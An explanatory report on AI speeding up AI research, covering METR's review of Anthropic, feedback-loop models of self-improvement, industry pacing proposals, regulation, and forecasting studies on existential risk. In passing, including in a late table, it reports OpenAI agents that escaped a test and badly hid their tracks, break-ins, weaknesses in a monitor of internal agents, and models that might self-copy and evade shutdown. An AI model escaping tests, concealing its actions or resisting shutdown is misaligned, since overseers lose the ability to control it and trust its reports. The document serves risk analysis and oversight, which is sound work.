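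Data from Epoch AI, the research organization that maintains the public version of the index, fit the first part of this account. The best score in the industry began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found acceleration on three of four measures. The exception was a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. Some of the acceleration may therefore reflect what developers chose to train for.

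OpenAI's falling loss needs a different explanation, because the loss is measured before reinforcement learning begins. gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining. When it succeeded, around March 2026, two years of ordinary human research could have improved its models all at once, and unused computing power would have allowed further quick gains. On this view, the steep fall reflects delayed progress and will flatten.

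Both explanations are plausible, and a year of noisy scores is not enough to rule out either. METR's attribution to AI deserves some extra weight because METR saw internal evidence that the two bloggers did not, but readers cannot check how well that evidence supports the attribution. Forecasters had also expected a smaller speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

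### When AI research would run away

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses METR's estimate to infer how much AI is helping researchers. Models improve through more training compute and better methods. If each normally provides half of the growth and compute keeps its old pace, methods must improve three times as fast for overall growth to double.

Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, and computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, tripling the rate of discovery takes nine times as much labour (3²). Easy discoveries also run out sooner, so Cotra roughly estimates that AI makes Anthropic's researchers ten times as fast. Staff there informally report a speedup of about twelve times.

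Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But in her model discoveries keep getting harder, so AI's help has to keep growing just to hold progress at the doubled rate. If the help stayed at tenfold, progress would gradually slow towards its old pace.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three links. More capable AI does more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. With computing power fixed, a simple version of the loop accelerates if

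a × b × r > 1.

Here a is how many times research labour doubles when AI's ability doubles, b is how many times total effort doubles when labour doubles, and r is how many times ability doubles when total effort doubles. The table uses invented values.

| Case | a | b | r | Product | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every link is fairly strong | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Keeps accelerating |
| Experiments need scarce computing power | 2 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.75 | Slows down |
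| New ideas quickly become harder to find | 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Slows down |

Davidson concluded from METR's findings that a is much higher than he had thought, and b and r slightly higher. He argues that unless hiring or computing power for experiments also grew faster, people who doubt AI's role should instead raise their estimate of r, because the same effort must have produced more progress. This partly answers nostalgebraist. But a single lucky discovery, such as a better way to train reasoning, is only weak evidence that the next one will take as little effort.

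The value of b is the least certain. Anthropic's progress doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the extreme view that extra labour is useless without extra chips. This doubling does not test Davidson's more moderate suggestion that computing power limits progress to several times today's pace. Some methods may work only in very large training runs, in which case researchers could not discover them by doing more work on small ones. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next twelve months, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific ones. Davidson concludes that the loop "could still go either way".

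Progress is also limited on work that can't be checked automatically, because reinforcement learning needs a clear signal of success. A research direction, for example, may take months to prove itself. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out well-specified experiments but is still much worse at choosing goals. METR likewise found that AI working entirely by itself could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers at Anthropic told METR that they had seen "signs of life".

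This is a bottleneck of the kind Thorstad describes. If choosing goals used to take a tenth of researchers' time, research labour can go at most ten times as fast. By Cotra's estimate, Anthropic would then already be at that limit, and further acceleration would require models with better judgement. If choosing goals took only a hundredth of their time, the limit would be a hundred times as fast. So a model that is poor at setting its own direction could still speed up research greatly if people can set directions quickly.

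A loop that eventually fades could also be dangerous. If it first squeezed five years of progress into one, governments and developers would have one year to do five years of preparation.

### What response is possible in the time available

On 12 September, Amodei called on the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, point out that METR was assessing his own company at the time. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 eight weeks later. A company that slows down alone may lose its lead without slowing the industry much, so the more detailed proposals involve limits that several companies would adopt.

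OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed such limits in November. Each company would promise not to pass a certain level of pretraining loss, among other measures, until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded for Anthropic by publishing the company's loss curve. He agrees that companies must avoid self-improvement without human oversight, but sees drawbacks in using loss as the limit. Pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a company could stay within the limit and still use reinforcement learning to make its models considerably more capable.

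Slowing development can help even if it doesn't stop. In the invented example of the faults, lengthening each generation from six months to nine would stop the backlog from growing. Companies would still have to agree on what counts as a generation and be able to check that competitors were keeping to the schedule.

Anthropic's experience with its own early-warning threshold shows how hard that could be. The company says the threshold is reached when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In a document it made public in August, it said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of that document called it plausible that the speed-up exceeded a factor of 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from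 one of the indicators in the private version.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. In May, METR (2026) had judged that Anthropic's previous argument on the subject did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small, coarsely worded staff survey.

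Anthropic declared the threshold met on 10 November, in an amended securities filing, citing what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. That was almost four months after 15 July, about as long as the time horizon takes to double. The uncertainty runs from 1.3 to 3, so nobody could have established in July whether the company was above or below 2, and a threshold like this gives a warning only if the company acts while the measurement is still uncertain.

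Companies have dealt with particular faults faster. METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in the system OpenAI used in July to monitor its internal agents. By late October OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected the system in use, though Bot Mutiny notes that METR had not verified this. OpenAI also wrote in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run of its most capable models. METR had found that such runs were not monitored when its testing began.

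Governments can act quickly when they already have the power. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and they were back by 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). New rules take longer. The six companies that signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September have until 31 December to hire outside auditors, Reuters reported. The European Union has postponed the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems by 16 months, to December 2027.

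The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in the US Congress, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. But Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress had passed it at the start of December 2026, those measures would not begin until June 2028. If the time horizon kept doubling every four months, it would grow about 23-fold in those 18 months. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year.

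AI could also speed up the response by finding flaws in software, monitoring other models and helping with alignment research. But much alignment research can't be checked automatically, so AI may accelerate it less than work on capabilities. METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, which would have helped outsiders judge whether safety work was keeping up. Anthropic dropped that part midway through the assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion on it.

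## Which observations should change the estimates

People with different estimates of the danger can look at the same break-in or benchmark score and each feel that it confirms their view. How much an observation should change someone's estimate depends on their starting estimate and on how much more likely the observation is if the danger is real than if it is not.

### What makes an observation informative

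Suppose an incident of some kind has a 60% chance of happening by 2030 if AI is going to cause an existential catastrophe this century, and a 20% chance if it is not. The incident is three times as likely in the dangerous world, so anyone who sees it happen should multiply their odds by three:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (60% ÷ 20%).

If an incident triples the odds, an estimate of 1% (odds of 1 to 99) rises to 2.9% (3 to 99), and an estimate of 30% (30 to 70) rises to 56% (90 to 70). Two people who start with these estimates and fully agree about what the incident shows would therefore move by about 2 and 26 percentage points, and end up further apart.

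If 2030 passes without the incident, the odds that we are in the dangerous world halve, because the incident's absence is half as likely in that world (40%) as in the other (80%).

| Starting estimate | Chance this person gives the incident | Estimate if it happens | Estimate if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20.4% | 2.9% | 0.5% |
| 30% | 32% | 56% | 18% |

In each row, the estimates after the two possible results, weighted by the chance of each result, average to the starting estimate. This must hold for anyone whose probabilities are consistent, so people who expect the next few years' news to make them more worried, on balance, should be more worried already.

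A forecaster's current estimate should equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, describe a forecaster who noticed that their own estimate broke this rule. The forecaster had put the risk at 0.000001%, but thought there was about an even chance that events in the next seven years would change that figure, almost certainly upwards. The figure was therefore too low, and the forecaster multiplied it by ten. The same rule limits how likely sceptics can say they are to change their minds. Someone at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to news that would take them to 1%.

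### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

That forecaster was one of 22 people whom the Forecasting Research Institute brought together in April and May 2023, after its earlier tournament produced little agreement. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The eleven in the "concerned" group were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, had recommended many of them.

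Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on a forum, and every two weeks each held a video call with someone from the other side, in which they had to summarize each other's views. They also proposed about 250 possible cruxes, most of them events that might happen by 2030. The institute asked for ten-minute forecasts on 33 of these and longer ones on four.

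The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for a million years. Under this strict definition, a world in which billions of people lived under AI control would not count.

The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this change came from persuasion. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, three of them because governments and the public had begun to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4. Each side could state the other's best arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap.

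Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about what this stalemate shows. One suggested that the concerned side needs long theoretical arguments because it predicts a break with history. Another answered that an argument is probably too weak if it fails to persuade people with good forecasting records. But the sceptics' resistance is evidence against the argument only if a sound argument would have persuaded them. The concerned group resisted the sceptics' arguments about as firmly, so stubbornness explains the sceptics' resistance at least as well as a weak argument does.

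### What would change their minds

The table gives median answers for some of the cruxes. Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row won't necessarily average to the group's overall estimate.

| Event by 2030 | Chance: sceptics, concerned | Sceptics' risk if it happens, if not | Concerned group's risk if it happens, if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1%, 25% | 1%, 0.1% | 25%, 23% |
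| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 5%, 30% | 1%, 0.02% | 28%, 17% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 3%, 20% | 0.1%, 0.1% | 6%, 32% |
| Two major powers are at war for a year | 2%, 11.5% | 0.2%, 0.12% | 40%, 19% |
| The US economy has grown by 4% a year since 2023 | 10%, 25% | 0.1%, 0.1% | 25%, 25% |

Rosenberg and colleagues ranked the questions by how much the answer should improve a person's forecast. If p is the present estimate, c is the chance of the event, and p₁ and p₀ are the estimates after it happens or fails to happen, the value of the question is

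c × D(p₁, p) + (1 − c) × D(p₀, p),

where D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)). D is zero if the estimate stays the same and grows as it moves. They then compared this value with the value of learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. Take someone at 20% who gives an event a 35% chance, and who would move to 28% if it happened and 15.7% if it didn't. For that person the question is worth about 2% of certainty.

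The best questions were about that good. Answering the top one was worth 1.2% as much as knowing the outcome for certain to the median sceptic, and 2.4% as much to the median concerned participant. Each group's top question asked whether people like themselves would change their minds, probably because participants assumed that such people would have seen good new evidence. They trusted the other side less, and the median sceptic would not change their estimate at all if alignment researchers changed their minds.

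The question about self-copying models narrowed the gap most, but only slightly. In a typical pair, the sceptic put the danger at 0.2% and the concerned participant at 22.9%. If METR found that models had self-copying abilities, the concerned participant would rise to 30.5% and the sceptic only to 0.22%, widening the gap. If it did not, the concerned participant would fall to 19.4%. Both thought such a finding unlikely, so on average they could expect the gap to shrink by about one percentage point, or 5%. The concerned participant's answers imply that the finding is about 1.5 times as likely in a dangerous world as in a safe one. For the median sceptic, who would go from 0.1% to 1% after such a finding, the ratio is about ten.

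Much of the dispute was about the longer run. Both groups gave roughly a 90% chance that AI would surpass people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Participants also estimated the chance of a wider set of bad outcomes from AI, including the loss of half the population and a collapse in human wellbeing.

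| When the first bad outcome happens | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100–2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200–3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 70% | 60% |

The sceptics expected robots to lag behind software and many important tasks to still need people. They also gave a 20% chance that people would build powerful AI this century without deploying it widely. Signs that AI is spreading early should raise their estimates of the danger, since they relied on having more time. Timing doesn't explain the whole gap between the two groups, though. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100 was 0.02%, while the other group's was 12%.

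### Conditional trees

The institute also tried to find more informative questions by interviewing people one at a time. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. A conditional tree is a diagram of events that lead towards an outcome, and the number on each branch shows how much that event changes the outcome's probability. In the paper's invented medical example, learning that someone is vaccinated halves their estimated chance of infection, and then learning that they were exposed to the disease multiplies it by 3.5, which makes it 1.75 times the original estimate.

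Interviewers asked 21 experts and three superforecasters how likely AI was to cause extinction by 2100. They then asked them to name events at three successive dates, such as 2030, 2050 and 2070, that were at least 10% likely and would change that estimate considerably. The team turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, then about 20 minutes on each of the most promising ones. They also rated ten popular AI questions from forecasting websites.

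Among questions due to be answered by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The best question overall, about AI causing large-scale deaths and an ineffectual response to them, was 6.3% as informative as certainty, compared with 0.28% for the best popular question. Superforecasters and experts both gave their top rating for 2030 to a question about AI systems shutting people out of ordinary life, for instance by keeping 5% of a country's adults from voting in a national election.

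The eight superforecasters were all sceptics who had taken part in the earlier collaboration, so these ratings mainly show what would change the minds of people like them. Several high scores also depended on one enthusiastic rater. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) now invites the public to forecast extinction with and without each of the four best indicators, which could provide a larger sample.

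### Which cruxes events have settled

Most of the 2023 cruxes stay open until 2030. The clearest exception is whether AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of Hilbert's unsolved problems or a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution met that condition in September 2026. The sceptics had given this a 20% chance and the concerned group 10%, and neither group thought it would change their risk estimates much. The sceptics' median risk was 0.12% if it happened and 0.10% if it didn't. The concerned group's was lower if it happened, at 20% rather than 24%.

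By the participants' own account, one of AI's most famous achievements is hardly evidence about extinction. They may have underrated it, because it came so early and their disagreement depended so much on timing. People are also unreliable judges of what will change their estimates. Concerned participants mostly expected new policies to make little difference, but several lowered their estimates during the project because of political attention to AI.

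Two other cruxes are partly settled. The first is whether an AI system will forecast better than a team of superforecasters in 2030. The institute has since found that models have probably reached parity on its own benchmark. The second is whether a developer will try to disable or destroy an expensive model after it seeks power, which includes autonomous hacking. The 2026 break-ins meet that condition, but the developer must also try to disable or destroy the model.

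### Five signals and where they stand

The LEAP panel has forecast one signal, which is whether the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2030. The experts' median was 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034. The US export-control order of 12 June 2026, issued just after the survey closed, did not count because both Anthropic models had already been released. According to Lawfare, OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The institute is watching whether the government's actions in that case meet its criteria.

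The evidence on how well alignment training generalizes is mixed. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, which cut the models' own misbehaviour on a quite different test to about zero. But Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly".

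Few people have published forecasts for the other signals, so most of the expectations in this table follow from each position's arguments.

| Signal | Near-certain catastrophe | Real but minority risk | Normal technology | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models sustain themselves without human help | Expected once they are able enough | Plausible; what matters is whether people can still shut them down | Small cases at most, which ordinary controls contain | METR found small rogue deployments plausible in early 2026, but not highly robust ones |
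| Concealed misbehaviour outside tests | Expected, and harder to catch in each generation | Some, caught often enough to learn from | Rare and clumsy | OpenAI's agents hid their tracks badly after escaping a test; Anthropic found no concealment in its four break-ins |
| An AI system kills 10,000 people or does $10 billion of damage within three days | May never come before the final failure | Likely before anything worse | Possible where defences are weak, and followed by repairs | No known case |
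| Alignment methods hold in new situations | Not with current techniques | Perhaps, with help from AI | Useful, but not the main protection | Some success in experiments, often poor results elsewhere |
| A government restricts a first release | Too little unless it stops superintelligence | Likely after warnings, and helpful | Possible, but shows more about politics than danger | No order that counts; 50% by 2030 |

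The first and fourth signals best distinguish the positions. An agent network that survived a company's determined effort to remove it would be very surprising on the normal-technology view. Alignment training that kept working as models became far more capable would be almost as surprising to Yudkowsky and Soares. People who worry mainly about societal harm would learn more from fraud losses and workers' share of income.

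### Interest rates as evidence

Investors have money at stake, so market prices might show what well-informed people really expect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that an expectation of transformative AI should raise real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, whether investors expect it to go well or badly. People who expect to be much richer soon want to borrow against that income, and people who expect to die have less reason to save. In both cases, lenders can charge more. The simplest version is

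r = ρ + γg + δ.

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is ordinary impatience, g is the expected yearly growth in consumption, and δ is the yearly chance of extinction. As in Jones's calculations, γ measures how quickly extra income loses its value. The table sets ρ at 1% and γ at 1.

| What investors expect | g | δ | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth | 2% | 0 | 3% |
| Ordinary growth, with a 10% risk of extinction over ten years | 2% | 1.05% | 4.05% |
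| Ordinary growth, with a 10% risk of extinction every year | 2% | 10% | 13% |
| Very fast growth and no extinction | 10% | 0 | 11% |

In the original blog post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly underestimating it. Low rates are good evidence that investors did not expect explosive growth or a 10% yearly risk. They are much weaker evidence about an estimate like Hubinger's, because government borrowing or a change in central bank policy can easily move rates by one percentage point.

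The formula also assumes a particular response to good and bad prospects. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. If AI brought new goods, such as cures that nobody can buy today, people might save for them instead of borrowing. People who fear extinction might also keep saving, since their savings will matter only if they survive. A trader who is right about extinction can profit only if other investors come to agree while there is still time to spend the money.

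However, saving for an AI future doesn't necessarily keep interest rates low. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumes that each household's share of future AI labour depends on its wealth when the technology arrives. In its model, households compete to build wealth beforehand, which raises one-year interest rates to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without this competition. If the model is right, low rates are stronger evidence that investors don't expect such AI soon. But high rates would be harder to interpret, because this competition could raise them even if investors had no fear of extinction.

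### When both sides claim the same event

Very fast economic growth would not settle the argument. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants how their estimate of the risk would change if world output grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. Ten of the 22 said it would rise, eight said it would fall and four said it would stay the same. Some took such growth as a sign that people could control very powerful AI, and others as a sign that dangerous AI was close. The concerned group would also be divided if METR found self-copying models. One member would add ten percentage points because dangerous AI would be arriving sooner, while another would be slightly reassured that the tests had caught it.

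A serious accident is the hardest observation to interpret, because it shows that AI is more dangerous than people thought but may also frighten them into making it safer. Suppose someone starts at 10%, and an accident is three times as likely if the danger is real. The accident alone raises the estimate to 25%. If governments and companies then remove more than 60% of the danger, the final estimate is below 10%, and the accident has lowered the long-run risk. To bring the estimate back to its starting point, the response would have to remove about 47% of the danger for someone who started at 30%, and 66% for someone who started at 1%.

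This may partly explain why the two groups in the collaboration reacted differently to a question about escalating accidents. The question described an accident in which AI kills 10,000 people or does $1 billion of damage within three days, followed within three years by another ten times as bad. After about an hour's thought, the median sceptic's estimate of existential risk if this happened was 1.3%, up from 0.1%. The concerned group's median was 17%, lower than its overall estimate. These forecasts are fragile, because the concerned group had answered 37% when it had only ten minutes, and individual answers given after the longer time ranged from 6% to 90%.

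Some LEAP forecasters expected warning events to prompt protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. How much those rules would help depends on the kind of accident that prompted them. If an AI agent blacked out a region by mistake, governments would probably tighten the rules for power grids, but those rules would do little about a model that hides what it is doing.
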